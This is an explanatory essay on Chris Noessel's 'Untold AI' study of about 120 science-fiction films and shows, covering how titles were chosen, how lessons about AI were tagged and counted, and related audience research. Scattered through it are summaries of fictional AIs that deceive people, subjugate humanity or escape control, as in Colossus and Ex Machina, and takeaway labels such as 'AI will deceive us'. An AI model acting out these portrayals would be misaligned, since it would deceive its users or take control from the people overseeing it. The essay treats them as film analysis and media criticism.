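# How Chris Noessel's "Untold AI" drew lessons about AI from science-fiction films and shows

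## What the study asked, and how the films and shows were chosen

In 2018, the designer Chris Noessel published "Untold AI", a series of blog posts about artificial intelligence in science-fiction films and television. He listed about 120 titles, noted what a viewer might conclude from each about real AI, and compared those lessons with what AI experts were publicly calling for. If experts called for something that no film or show had conveyed, he counted it as an untold story.

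Noessel and Nathan Shedroff wrote *Make It So* (2012), a book about what designers can learn from the interfaces in science fiction. When Noessel wrote "Untold AI", he worked at IBM and ran Sci-fi interfaces, the blog where he continued the book's work.

Noessel gave his reasons for the study in the opening post of *Untold AI* on Sci-fi interfaces. He argued that science fiction plays an informal and mostly unacknowledged part in setting what the public expects of AI, and that those expectations affect people's attitudes, conversations, behaviour at work and votes. If the same misleading stories kept recurring, he thought someone should ask the people who make science fiction for different ones. He wanted them to take their influence more seriously, without turning entertainment into propaganda. His account of that influence was his own reasoning, and he cited no research on audiences. The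 study therefore examines what stories imply and assumes that they affect viewers.

### The plan and its precursor

Noessel planned six steps:

1. Settle the terms, and describe the groundwork from a workshop in Norway.
2. List the films and shows that deal with AI.
3. Work out the "takeaways" of each, meaning the lessons about real AI that an audience could reasonably draw from it.
4. Collect the demands that experts make in manifestos and books about the future of AI.
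5. Match the takeaways to the demands.
6. Find the demands that no takeaway matches, and suggest why.

Noessel called the last step a "diff", the programmer's word for a comparison that shows where two files differ. The choice of titles therefore matters more than it would in an ordinary count, where a missing film shifts a percentage by a point or so. A lesson found in only one film would end up among the untold stories if that film were left out. Noessel seems to have known this, since he asked readers above all for titles that might change his conclusions.

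He had made a similar comparison before, about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found a sign of another civilisation among so many stars. He finished that work in June 2016 with Sci-fi interfaces' *Back to the Forbidden Planet* (2016), though in April 2018 he dated it to the previous year. He took the explanations people have proposed and checked which ones films and shows adopt. For each explanation, he asked what humanity should do if it were true, and what would follow from acting or failing to act. The most common one on screen was what he called the prime directive, after the *Star Trek* rule against interfering with less advanced worlds, in which aliens keep silent until we pass some test. He thought the explanation most worth telling was that technology destroys the civilisations that build it, but he found it only in *Forbidden Planet* (1956).

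Noessel's 2016 work already had the design of "Untold AI", which looks for the gap between the stories people tell and the stories they would do well to tell. One large difference is who decided which stories were worth telling. In 2016 Noessel decided himself, using a chart that he admitted was more craft than science, while in 2018 he took the answer from experts' documents.

Noessel also changed how he counted. For the Fermi series, Sci-fi interfaces counted each diegesis (the world in which a story takes place) once, however many films or episodes shared it. *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* each counted as one, and the total was 53. In 2018 he listed each film separately, so *Star Wars* took up six lines and long franchises counted for more. The Fermi series also contains an arithmetic error. Noessel wrote that only eight shows gave a reason for the aliens' silence, but he named twelve, and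 his percentages (8% for one title, 25% for three, 33% for four) are percentages of twelve.

### Three classes of AI

For "Untold AI", Noessel used three loose classes of AI rather than a formal definition. Narrow AI learns and makes decisions within one domain but cannot apply its knowledge to another. His real-world examples were the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the Nest thermostat and self-driving cars, and his example from film was Karen, the assistant in the hero's suit in *Spider-Man: Homecoming*. General AI thinks more or less as a person does and adapts to new domains, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Super AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than general AI. Noessel doubted that any film or show had depicted a true super AI, because human characters keep outwitting the machines, but he thought Deep Thought in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the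 machine intelligence of *The Matrix* and the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* came close.

Noessel separated narrow, general and super AI because he thought each called for different stories. Narrow AI was already in use in 2018, had no motives of its own and, in his view, became safer as it became more intelligent. General AI, which he called speculative, would instead become more dangerous. Super AI carried the gravest risk because a badly chosen goal could lead it to wipe people out as a side effect. It might also help with disease, war and climate change if its goal were chosen well.

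General AI dominated the list. In an instalment of Sci-fi interfaces' *Untold AI* on the stories' tone, Noessel explained that general AI is easier to write than the other kinds because it is another human character with one or two differences. A super AI leaves little room for a plot because it can out-think everybody, and a narrow AI is seldom worth the effort of explaining to the audience. He also warned that his data might undercount narrow AI, which is easy to overlook in the background of a scene.

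### From sticky notes to a list

The list began in autumn 2017 at an AI retreat at the Juvet Landscape Hotel in Norway, one of the places where Alex Garland shot *Ex Machina*. Participants proposed their own sessions, and Noessel's, called "AI Narratives", drew eight people. They wrote every screen AI they could think of on red sticky notes, some of them looking up titles online, and then grouped the notes by theme. Meanwhile, Noessel began a set of yellow notes with warnings from the AI community. He also tried to sort the examples by the plot types in *Save the Cat!*, Blake Snyder's screenwriting manual, but later decided that the plot types were no use for this. The group spent twice as long as planned and still got little further than grouping the notes.

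At home he checked the notes against a list on Wikipedia and added what was missing, along with a few titles that had the keyword "AI" on the film database IMDb. The Wikipedia page was probably the *List of artificial intelligence films*, since a copy from March 2026 and Noessel's list both have the entry "Der Herr der Welt (i.e. Master of the World)", with the same gloss. The page is for notable films in which AI is a protagonist or an essential part. If that rule applied in 2018, Wikipedia's editors did much of the selecting, by a standard that Noessel never discussed. The 2026 copy also has films that his list lacks, such as the 1935 Soviet film *Loss of Sensation*, though editors may have added them since.

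Noessel did not think his list was complete, but he thought it included the blockbusters and the popular shows, which he considered more important than obscure ones because more people see them. Yet the list on Sci-fi interfaces lacks some popular films. It includes six *Star Wars* films but omits *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Return of the Jedi* and *The Last Jedi*, although C-3PO, one of his own examples of general AI, appears in all three. It also omits *The Fifth Element*, even though he had used a gun from that film to illustrate narrow AI. The missing *Star Wars* films probably made little difference, since the ones he included feature the same robots. But a systematic search would have caught them, and without one, he may also have missed standalone titles that nothing else on the list would make up for.

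### What Noessel left out

Noessel considered only films and television shows. In Sci-fi interfaces' *Gendered AI initial results* (2019), a follow-up that reused the list, he explained that the blog had always kept to film and television because they show interfaces that a designer can review. He conceded that novels and stories have more freedom to experiment with ideas and would supply many more examples. That explanation suits the blog better than this study, which by his own account was not about interfaces. His argument about audience size is a stronger reason for preferring films to books, though a poor one for leaving out video games. When a reader suggested *Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 game about androids, he answered that he lacked the expertise to cover games.

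Within film and television, Noessel excluded automation that he called mundane. The doors in *Star Trek*, for example, detect living beings and apparently judge whether someone means to walk through. They might count as narrow AI, but he left them out because they offer little benefit and almost no risk. Everyday AI could still be included if a story showed it doing real good, or doing hidden harm across a whole society. He gave IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example of the good he would like to see on screen, and disclosed that IBM employed him. The rule is sensible for someone looking for lessons, but it means that AI that works perfectly and troubles nobody is the most likely to be left out.

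Noessel mentioned one exclusion only in the comments under the post, where he said he had made "a hard call" to leave out the ship's computer from the original *Star Trek* series. He described it as a kind of stoic guru. It answers spoken questions on almost any subject, so it is hardly mundane in the way the doors are, and no rule in the post excludes it.

Noessel had more trouble with comedies. He argued that it is hard to tell in a comedy what is part of the joke and what is true in the world of the story, and he left out the Fembots of the *Austin Powers* films for that reason. His list still includes *Dark Star*, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and an episode of *Rick and Morty*. He knew it included comedies. A later part of *Untold AI*, on Sci-fi interfaces, discusses the takeaway that AI will be "too human", and there he remarked that both of the shows that illustrate it are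 comedies and printed a still from *Dark Star*.

His 2019 wording is narrower and fits his practice better. He said that the blog usually avoids comedy that routinely breaks the fourth wall, in which characters repeatedly show that they know they are in a film, and gave *Spaceballs* as the example. *Dark Star* passes that test, since its astronauts take their absurd situation seriously. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* mostly passes, despite a narrator who talks to the audience. *Rick and Morty* is doubtful, because its characters sometimes acknowledge that they are in a television show. Yet the episode Noessel chose, "The Ricks Must Be Crazy", has an intelligent car that follows an order to keep a passenger safe with alarming literalness, which is close to what many AI researchers worry about. A strict ban on comedy would have excluded this episode and also Deep Thought, one of his three near-examples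 of super AI. He was probably right to apply the rule loosely, but nobody else could use it to predict which comedies he would admit.

In May 2026, Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, compiled a corpus using a stricter rule than Noessel's. It consists of 169 feature films in which AI is a primary driver of the plot, and it comes with a written codebook. The rule excludes Noessel's television series and eleven single episodes. It presumably also excludes *Spider-Man: Homecoming*, where the AI is a helper in the hero's suit, and *Pacific Rim*, where the monsters drive the plot. A second researcher could apply Maynard's rule more consistently, but it removes films in which AI is useful and in the background. Narrow AI mostly appears in that role, so there is reason to keep those films in a study of untold stories.

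### The story as the unit

Each line in the survey stands for one story, however many AIs it contains. Noessel defended this with *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, which has four: Ultron, JARVIS, Friday and Vision. He reasoned that if all the AIs in a story are evil, the implied advice is to keep away from AI, and if all are good, it is to press ahead. When a story has both, the advice comes from comparing them. It might be to avoid whatever made the evil one evil, or to make human welfare one of an AI's goals and give people an easy way to unplug it. Coding Ultron and Vision on separate lines would record one warning and one encouragement, but lose the advice that comes from the comparison.

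The principle is harder to apply to television. *Black Mirror*, an anthology of separate stories, has a line for each of the eight episodes Noessel selected. Single episodes of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, *Rick and Morty* and *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams* have a line each. *Doctor Who*, which the BBC first broadcast in 1963, has one line for the whole series. Noessel admitted that he had "to cheat a little" with long series, looking only at the Daleks, for instance, or only at the android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. A series that runs for decades can contain contradictory lessons about AI, which don't fit in one line. The Daleks are also an awkward choice for a study of AI, because they are living creatures inside metal casings.

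They would have failed the definition Noessel adopted a year later. For "Gendered AI", which began in April 2019, he went through the same films and shows but coded 327 characters instead of stories. On Sci-fi interfaces, he required that a character's intelligence reside in non-biological circuitry. The robot wives of *The Stepford Wives* (1975) therefore counted, but the wives in the 2004 remake did not, because they keep their human brains. He made an exception for the replicants of *Blade Runner* because they are manufactured.

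For each character he recorded, among other things, its body, its apparent gender, how good it is and whether it serves anyone. This let him ask questions he could not have answered from a list of stories. In one part of Sci-fi interfaces' *Gendered AI*, he found that male masters of AI characters outnumber female ones by about twelve to one. Some characters were hard to code. The Terminator robots all obey Skynet, a computer network that has no gender in the early films, a female one in *Terminator Salvation* and a male one in *Terminator Genisys*, so he gave the robots' master a different gender from film to film. Coding by story still made sense for the earlier study because it looked for lessons, which belong to a whole story rather than to a single character, as gender does.

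### The list in numbers

The list Noessel printed in April 2018 has 119 titles on a recount, from *Metropolis* (1927) to episodes of *Black Mirror* that Netflix released at the end of 2017. When he charted the titles by year, he found one or two early in the twentieth century, a rise between 1970 and 1990, a small lull, and then a steady presence from 1999 with a sharp increase after 2010. Film-makers' interest did not closely follow the "AI winters", the periods from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993 when research funding shrank. The chart shows raw numbers, so part of the recent increase may only reflect that more films and series were being made.

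A few weeks later he gave the total as 120. He had been adding titles that the blog had already reviewed but he had left off the list, which he called embarrassing oversights. *Forbidden Planet* is probably one of them, because it is missing from the printed list, the blog had reviewed it years before, and he discusses its robot in the post on tone. By July 2018, eleven posts into the series, Sci-fi interfaces was again reporting late entries. Figures from different posts can therefore be based on slightly different lists.

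US companies made or co-produced 103 of the 120 titles, or 86%. Noessel took the countries from IMDb, which goes by where the production companies are based, so a co-production counts for every country involved. The American lead surprised him because India and Nigeria both made more films overall than the United States. India had four titles in the survey and Nigeria had none, and he inferred that film-makers there are less interested in AI.

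His material cannot support that inference. He conceded on Sci-fi interfaces that the survey, IMDb and the review site Rotten Tomatoes most likely share a bias towards English, and in 2019 he added that he had reviewed only shows in English or with English dubbing or subtitles. The titles came from the memories of people at an English-speaking retreat and from English-language websites, so a number of Indian and Nigerian films about AI could exist without him finding them. A reader soon pointed out that he had missed the 2011 Catalan film *Eva*, about programming an artificial mind.

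Noessel also divided each country's titles by its total film output, using UNESCO figures, to see which country was most "obsessed" with AI. Australia came first with five titles, including two *Matrix* sequels and two *Resident Evil* films. The UNESCO figures cover only 1995 to 2015, while the survey starts in 1927. Noessel kept the older titles because, he wrote, dropping them would lose two thirds of the survey. Going by the release dates of the printed titles, a fair comparison would have lost only about one third. He also ranked countries by the average share of positive reviews for their films. He acknowledged the weakness of this ranking, in which Hungary came first because of *Blade Runner 2049* alone and Bulgaria came last because of *Automata*.

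Another of Noessel's figures needs correcting. In his post on tone, he reported that roughly 84% of the surveyed shows have robots, by which he meant AI in a mobile body, while 42% have disembodied AI and 16% have both. If every show has at least one kind, the first two shares minus the overlap should equal 100%, but they equal 110%. Some weeks later, on Sci-fi interfaces, he recalled the share with robots as about 74%, which brings the total to 100%, so the 84 is most likely a typo. In a survey of 120 shows, the corrected shares come to about 89 with robots and 50 with disembodied AI, including 19 with both.

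## How a takeaway was drawn from each story

### Two definitions

Noessel defined a takeaway in two different ways. In his April 2018 plan on Sci-fi interfaces, it was what an audience would reasonably presume about real AI. When he reached that step in May, he looked for a course of action instead, and asked of each title, "What does this show imply that we should do, right now, about AI?"

In the May post on Sci-fi interfaces, Noessel explained that "takeaways" was his shorter name for "strategic imperatives", and that he had avoided "morals" because the word has too much baggage. But the list in that post fits the April definition better, because none of its 35 takeaways is an instruction. Of the 35, 32 describe what AI or people will do, such as "AI will be evil" or "Humans will pair with AI as hybrids". The other three are general statements, such as "Who controls the drones has the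 power".

A prediction such as "AI will be evil" doesn't determine what people should do. They might refuse to build it, fit it with an off switch, or make sure their own side has it first. The experts' documents contain recommendations for action, so Noessel had to use his own judgement to match the takeaways to them.

Also, only two of the 35 takeaways specify one of Noessel's three classes of AI: general AI will live among us as regular citizens, and super AI will influence humanity through money. The others are worded so broadly that "AI will be evil", taken literally, includes devices as simple as thermostats.

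### From one machine to all of them

Noessel knew that any lesson drawn from a story was disputable, because the story may show only what happened once. He imagined questioning D. F. Jones, who wrote the novel behind *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, and Jones objecting that he had called one computer fascist, not every super AI.

Noessel did not think such a protest would settle the matter. He described the blog's approach as New Criticism, a school of literary criticism that interprets a work from its text and sets aside what the author meant. Unlike the New Critics, who also distrusted readers' reactions, he considered the audience. His rule was that viewers may fairly treat a story's AI as typical of its class unless the story marks it as unusual, for example by having a character say so or by showing other AIs in the same world behaving differently.

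*Demon Seed* (1977) is the simplest case. A computer imprisons its creator's wife and forces her to bear its child, and the film has no comparable AI that behaves better, so the takeaway under the rule is "AI will be evil". Noessel called this lesson dumb but recorded it because he was collecting what stories imply, whether or not it is true.

In *Colossus* (1970), an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, and together they force humanity to obey them. The Soviet machine could have shown that Colossus was an exception, but it joins in, so both count as typical under the rule. Over several posts on Sci-fi interfaces, Noessel connected the film with AI that subjugates people, makes privacy impossible, will not give up its goals, solves problems that humans cannot, and keeps other AIs in balance. The last takeaway is doubtful because the two computers soon merge, though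 Noessel did add "at least for a while" in *Untold AI video*. Another viewer could draw the opposite lesson, that AIs will side with each other against us.

Noessel drew the takeaway "AI will need help learning" from "The Ricks Must Be Crazy", the *Rick and Morty* episode with the over-literal car. As the passenger rules out the car's methods of protecting her, it finds new ones that she likes little better. He concluded that someone has to explain to a machine what counts as reasonable. The episode would fit at least two other takeaways equally well: that AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways, and that it will be an "unreasonable optimizer", meaning it will pursue its goal by means most people would reject. His post mentions only the one about learning, which is the most hopeful of the three because it implies that teaching would help.

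Noessel's rule is weakest for films with a single AI. Because these films show no other machine behaving differently, under the rule a villainous AI stands for all AI unless a character calls it a freak. Viewers of a crime film do not conclude that people are murderers, because they know plenty of people who are not. But few viewers in 2018 knew any AI that could talk and act like a film character, which is the best reason to think the rule described how they interpreted these films.

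### Tagging the shows

Noessel went through his list one show at a time, and his procedure amounts to a short loop:

1. Take the next show and think about its story.
2. Ask what the story implies about AI.
3. If the list already has a takeaway like that, tag the show with it.
4. If not, add a new takeaway and tag the show with that.
5. Move on when the story has no more to offer.

Noessel's spreadsheet has a row for each show and a column for each takeaway, so a show can be tagged with many takeaways. This was not possible at the workshop in Norway, because a sticky note can only be in one place. *Person of Interest*, a series about two rival surveillance AIs, might have gone under "Multiple AIs will balance" but nowhere else. Noessel later named nine AI issues that the series illustrates, including control through money and "mind crimes", which means making virtual minds suffer.

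He also dropped one of the workshop's clusters, "Used to be human", which covered characters like the scientist in *Transcendence*, who becomes an AI when his colleagues upload his mind. Noessel agreed that screen science fiction has plenty of these characters, but he could not see what anyone should do about them. He applied the May definition more strictly here than he did to "AI will want to become human" and "Neutrality is AI's promise", which stayed on the list although they offer no clearer advice. Part of the dropped cluster reappears in two other takeaways, about people choosing to copy themselves as AI and about the unintended effects of copying minds.

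The list of takeaways grew during the tagging, so Noessel checked the early shows against fewer takeaways than the later ones. If he added a takeaway at the eightieth show, the first 79 would lack that tag unless he went back to them. In the posts that explain the tagging, he doesn't mention going back, having a second person tag the same shows, or using a codebook (a written set of definitions and examples for deciding when a tag applies).

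Noessel revised his takeaways at least once. In July 2018, he added the manifesto from the Norwegian retreat, which made him realise that he needed another takeaway, that AI will enable or require new models of governance. He remarked that it "had a fair number of movies, too", so his first pass had missed a lesson that was already in the films. An overlooked lesson, like a film missing from the list, could make a story seem untold when films had already told it.

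Noessel had no codebook, and a second person could not have predicted both of his decisions in the two borderline cases below, though each is defensible. On Sci-fi interfaces, he considered whether any show combines "Who controls the drones has the power" with "AI will seek to subjugate us". The nearest candidate was the Iron Legion, a squad of robots in the Marvel films. He ruled it out because the friendly AI JARVIS controlled the robots, while the hostile Ultron only scavenged them for parts. He was more generous with *Psycho-Pass: The Movie*, in which corrupt officials control a crime-prevention system. He credited the film with the lesson about drones because, he reasoned, whoever controls the algorithms also controls the drones.

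Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) used a more fixed procedure in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. They chose 115 fictional AIs by three criteria and analysed them on nine set elements, working with critics and writers. This meant asking the same questions about every AI, but a fixed set has no room for lessons nobody thought of beforehand, which Noessel could add to his growing list.

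### What a second coder would have added

Noessel said that the takeaways were debatable and that finding them was "more of a craft than a science". Researchers who classify texts or films often have two people code the same material separately and then measure how much they agree. Doing the same here would have shown how debatable the takeaways were.

Simple percentages make agreement on rare tags look better than it is. Noessel had no second coder, but suppose two coders went through 120 shows looking for one takeaway, and each tagged 12 shows, with six in common. They would agree on 90% of the shows, mostly because neither tagged them, even though only half of each coder's tags matched the other's.

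| | Coder B tags the show | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A tags the show | 6 | 6 |
| Coder A does not | 6 | 102 |

The coders agree on 108 of the 120 shows, or 90%. But 102 of those are shows that neither of them tagged, and two people who tagged at random would also agree about most shows. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each coder tags a tenth of the shows, so by chance both would tag a given show 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would leave it untagged 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone therefore produces 82% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

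kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.7 before they rely on a coding. At a kappa of 0.44, the coders have tagged 18 shows between them and agree on only a third of them.

Rarer takeaways depend even more on who tags the shows. If one coder finds a takeaway in a single show and the other finds it in none, they agree on 119 of 120 shows, or over 99%, but kappa is zero, and whether that story counts as told depends entirely on which coder's tags are used. A common takeaway such as "AI will be useful servants" would still count as told after many such disagreements.

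### The tone score

Noessel also scored each show's attitude to AI from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). He conceded on Sci-fi interfaces that the scores were arguable and said he had kept the scale coarse to protect himself. The *Terminator* series starts very negative and rises once Arnold Schwarzenegger's robot changes sides. *Transformers* scores 0 because its good and bad robots balance out. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* scores 2 for the android Data, even though Data has an evil brother, Lore, whom Noessel dismissed as a "blip".

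A coarse scale prevents quarrels over small differences, but it makes each remaining disagreement larger because one step is a quarter of the whole range. Noessel averaged the scores by year and found that films began very negative with *Metropolis*, turned positive in the 1950s and ended slightly negative in 2017. The positive scores for the 1950s come from three films, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, *Forbidden Planet* and *The Invisible Boy*. The 2017 average is so close to zero that somewhat different scores could have made it positive.

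Noessel also used the scores to estimate what kind of AI different viewers had seen, though he never studied actual viewers. He compared a hypothetical viewer who had seen every show with one who had seen only those of the last 35 years, a span he based on the ages at which people go to the cinema most. After 1973, the second viewer saw friendlier AI than the first, because *Metropolis* was no longer among the shows counted for that viewer. From 2003, the second viewer saw darker AI. The gap was never large and had almost closed by 2017.

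### Whether viewers draw such lessons

Isabella Hermann, a researcher in Berlin, objects to reading fictional AI literally. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (Hermann, 2020), she argued that *Ex Machina*, in which the robot Ava deceives two men and escapes, is about men who feel threatened by intelligent women, not about robots. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021), she argued that films are a poor guide to the technology because film-makers give an AI whatever abilities the drama needs. She added that the AI is often a metaphor, and she read Colossus as an expression of the individual's helplessness before dictatorships and other overpowering structures. She also warned that taking such machines literally draws attention away from the way governments and companies use AI to score, steer and watch people.

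Noessel could answer that he was asking what audiences conclude, whatever the films mean, and Hermann's warning makes sense only if many people do take fictional AI literally. But Noessel looked only for lessons about AI, so his tags would miss what a viewer learned from *Ex Machina* about sexism in the technology industry. The two also disagree about the remedy. Noessel wanted film-makers to tell stories closer to the experts' concerns, while Hermann thinks that science communication is responsible for accuracy and that fiction has other purposes.

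For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2*, *Her* and other titles to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, then used the discussions to write a questionnaire. In spring 2020, 1,222 US residents answered it. Their mix of ages, education levels and genders was close to that in the census.

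When asked what AI can do, 624 respondents (about half) said it could replace human jobs, while only 228 (19%) said it could take over the world. By contrast, "AI will seek to subjugate us" is among the most common takeaways on Noessel's list, and none of the original 35 is about losing jobs. Many people must have got the idea that AI could replace jobs from somewhere other than the lessons he found. Respondents who said they learned about AI from entertainment were also no more likely than others to believe it could take over the world.

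Nader and colleagues did find a link between people's beliefs about AI and how realistic they thought its portrayal in entertainment was. Among respondents with an opinion on whether they could have an emotional relationship with an AI, 42% of those who thought the portrayal realistic said they could, against 15% of those who thought it unrealistic. The paper also reports that people who thought the portrayal realistic were 1.3 times as likely to believe in a takeover, but that figure is an odds ratio. The counts are 108 of 455 people (24%) against 33 of 175 (19%). A standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the difference could easily be chance. The paper reports 0.005, perhaps because its test included people who were neutral about realism. Even the stronger link, with emotional relationships, does not show that films cause beliefs, since someone who already expects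 to love a machine will find *Her* more realistic.

The survey also allows a rough check on the tone scores. Half the respondents thought *Star Trek* portrays AI both positively and negatively, while 31% called its portrayal positive and 7% negative. For *Terminator*, 40% chose the mixed answer, 35% negative and 16% positive. Noessel's scores lean the same way but are more extreme, although the respondents judged whole franchises.

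Nader and colleagues describe an incident that supports Noessel more directly. When the New York police acquired robot dogs in 2020, residents and city councillors compared them to the killer machines in "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode on his list. The contract ended in April 2021. The episode was probably not the only reason, but it gave objectors an image everyone could recognise.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, found the same use of fiction when they interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied technical subjects. Each was asked to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and, separately, to say what they really expected. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Most used it for the bad future, which they described fluently, sometimes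 just by naming *The Matrix*. Their descriptions of the good future were short and vague, such as better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes.

Most of the students thought that science fiction exaggerated a real problem, though six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. The students tended to put the worst outcomes one or two centuries away. A few had become more favourable to AI because they found the films too negative. The later group relied less on films, since many had used ChatGPT or similar programs. Sixty students in one city cannot represent audiences in general, but the interviews show how a person can use a film to think about AI without believing it, which a survey misses.

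This is awkward for the April definition. A student who watches *The Terminator* and concludes that people may find AI somewhat hard to control has not presumed that AI will be evil. Noessel could retreat to the May definition, which depends on what a show implies rather than what any viewer believes. He would then have to give up part of his reason for the study, which was that these stories shape what the public expects. The interviews support a more modest claim, that films supply the futures people find easy to picture. That claim still gives him grounds to look for missing stories, and a few of the students also asked for science fiction about a future worth aiming for.

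## How the takeaways were counted, and what the counts show

### The ranking

After tagging the shows, Noessel counted how many carried each takeaway and listed all 35 takeaways on Sci-fi interfaces in order of frequency. The table shows the ten most common and the six rarest. Its last column gives the average Tomatometer score of the shows with each takeaway. A show's score is the percentage of critics' reviews that the website Rotten Tomatoes classes as positive.

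| Rank | Takeaway | Average Tomatometer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will be useful servants | 71% |
| 2 | Evil will use AI for evil | 60% |
| 3 | AI will seek to subjugate us | 68% |
| 4 | AI will deceive us | 72% |
| 5 | AI will be "special" citizens | 58% |
| 6 | AI will seek liberation | 74% |
| 7 | AI will be evil | 64% |
| 8 | AI will solve problems or do work humans cannot | 82% |
| 9 | AI will evolve quickly | 62% |
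| 10 | AI will spontaneously emerge sentience or emotions | 42% |
| 30 | AI will be too human | 70% |
| 31 | Super AI will influence through money | 60% |
| 32 | Humans will willingly replicate themselves as AI | 58% |
| 33 | Humans will pair with AI as hybrids | 62% |
| 34 | AI will be truly alien | 93% |
| 35 | AI will not be able to fool us | 96% |

"Evil will use AI for evil" ranks five places above "AI will be evil", so Noessel found more shows in which bad people misuse AI than in which the AI is bad from the start.

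Noessel's written list ranks the takeaways without giving the number of shows for each, but his later posts give two of those numbers. He named twelve shows for the tenth-place takeaway, which is about spontaneous sentience, and said that the 30th-place one, "AI will be too human", had two. Unless he changed the tags in the weeks between those posts, each of the top nine has at least twelve shows and each of the bottom six has at most two.

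The order at the bottom is therefore close to arbitrary, since one more show would lift the last takeaway level with the 30th or past it. "Humans will pair with AI as hybrids" ranks surprisingly low, given that the survey includes four *RoboCop* films, in which a company rebuilds a policeman as part machine. Someone who counted those films toward the takeaway would have placed it much higher.

### What counts as one story

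Noessel wrote that he had weighed every diegesis equally, so that *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which ran for seven seasons, counts for as much as *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. What he actually weighed equally were the lines of his list, where, unlike in the Fermi series, one world can have several. These are the largest groups in the list he printed on Sci-fi interfaces:

| Franchise | Lines in the list |
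|---|---|
| *Black Mirror* | 8 |
| *Star Wars* | 6 |
| *Terminator* | 5 |
| *Transformers* | 5 |
| Marvel's *Avengers* films and related titles | 5 |
| *Alien*, including *Prometheus* | 4 |
| *RoboCop*, including the 2014 remake | 4 |
| *Resident Evil* | 4 |
| *Star Trek* | 4 |

These nine franchises take up 45 of the 119 lines, or 38%. The eight lines for *Black Mirror* are easy to defend because it is an anthology, but the five for *Terminator* are harder to defend because the films keep returning to the same hostile network, Skynet. If all five shared a takeaway, counting them as one world would lower that takeaway's total by four shows, which is a third of the tenth-place takeaway's total. Noessel called the series "overweighted" and decided to note the bias and move on.

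Noessel had considered weighting by screen time, or by the time a show spends on the issue in question, and expected that either would change the results. He wrote that audiences have probably spent much longer on Data's wish to be human than on Ultron's wish to destroy humanity. But measuring this would have taken far more work than he could put into a hobby blog, and he added that the count was a "Fermi problem" anyway, a rough estimate that isn't expected to be precise. That is a fair defence of the difference between the top and bottom of the ranking, which would probably remain under any sensible way of counting, but it doesn't help to decide whether third place belongs above fourth.

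Noessel gave no separate reason for ignoring audience size, although he considered blockbusters important. Box-office takings are much easier to find than minutes of screen time, though they would not have covered television. The extra lines for franchises may accidentally correct a little for ignoring audience size, because studios tend to make sequels to films that drew large audiences. The correction is crude, since *Resident Evil* gets four lines and *2001* gets one.

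### The charts over time

Noessel then charted the seven most common takeaways on Sci-fi interfaces. For each year from 1927 to 2017, he plotted the percentage of that year's shows that had each takeaway. He warned that the early percentages would often reach 100%, because there was at most one show a year until 1977. He expected lower peaks from 2007, when there were always several shows a year. He called the years in between "a bit of a crapshoot".

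His statement about the early years is almost right. The printed list has only twelve titles from before 1977, and 1968 is the only one of those years with more than one, *2001* and *Barbarella*. A single title therefore accounts for 50 percentage points in 1968 and 100 in each of the other early years that has one. In 2017, which has at least ten titles, a single title accounts for ten points at most.

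Noessel observed that no single takeaway dominates as the number of shows grows, and he attributed this to storytellers wanting to be different from one another. The same pattern would appear even if they had no such wish. Suppose that every show had a 20% chance of including a certain takeaway, whatever its makers had seen. In years with one show, the takeaway would appear in 100% of shows one year in five, but in years with ten shows, it would appear in at least 50% of them only about one year in thirty.

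From these charts and his earlier scores for tone, Noessel divided the history of screen AI into five eras:

- the 1940s and 1950s, with optimism about robots
- the 1960s to the 1980s, with fears of authoritarian technology
- the 1980s to 2005, with "plain old evil AI"
- 2005 to 2013, which he found "all over the place", though with less accidental sentience and less clumsy evil
- from 2013, a boom in stories about AI, which he called a silver age

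The printed list has no title from the 1940s. The optimism of the 1950s comes from only three films, and two of them, *Forbidden Planet* and *The Invisible Boy*, feature the same robot, Robby. For the authoritarian era, Noessel traced the big bumps in the chart to *Doctor Who* (1963), *Alphaville* (1965) and *Colossus* (1970). Each was the only title counted for its year, so any takeaway it carried registered as 100% for that year.

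Noessel also dated evil AI differently from post to post. In his Sci-fi interfaces post on tone, he wrote that a period he summed up as "it's complicated" began in the 1980s, when portrayals were moving towards neutral. A few weeks later, he wrote that the era of plain old evil AI began in that same decade. In June, on Sci-fi interfaces, he placed evil AI especially between 1965 and 1985. The first two descriptions might both be true, because average tone and the frequency of one takeaway can move separately. The last two are harder to reconcile, and in the post that named the eras he also wrote that inherently evil AI had never dominated. The eras are best treated as a well-informed viewer's impressions.

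Noessel's comments on individual trends are more useful because they give reasons that someone could check. He thought AI made a convenient villain because a film can condemn it without condemning any particular people. In recent shows, he saw more stories in which AI fools us, with robots that look human or with fake media. He suggested two reasons for this. The first was that using dialogue to establish that an actor is a robot costs less than prosthetics or computer graphics, but that was just as true in 1960, so it can't explain a recent rise. The second, that fake media had become a real threat, fits the timing better.

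### Ratings by takeaway

The averages in the table's last column come from a post on Sci-fi interfaces addressed to writers, directors and producers. Noessel looked up each show's Tomatometer score and averaged the scores for each takeaway, leaving out shows without one. He did this "on a lark" and did not claim the data were clean. The resulting list has 34 takeaways because it omits "AI will make privacy impossible".

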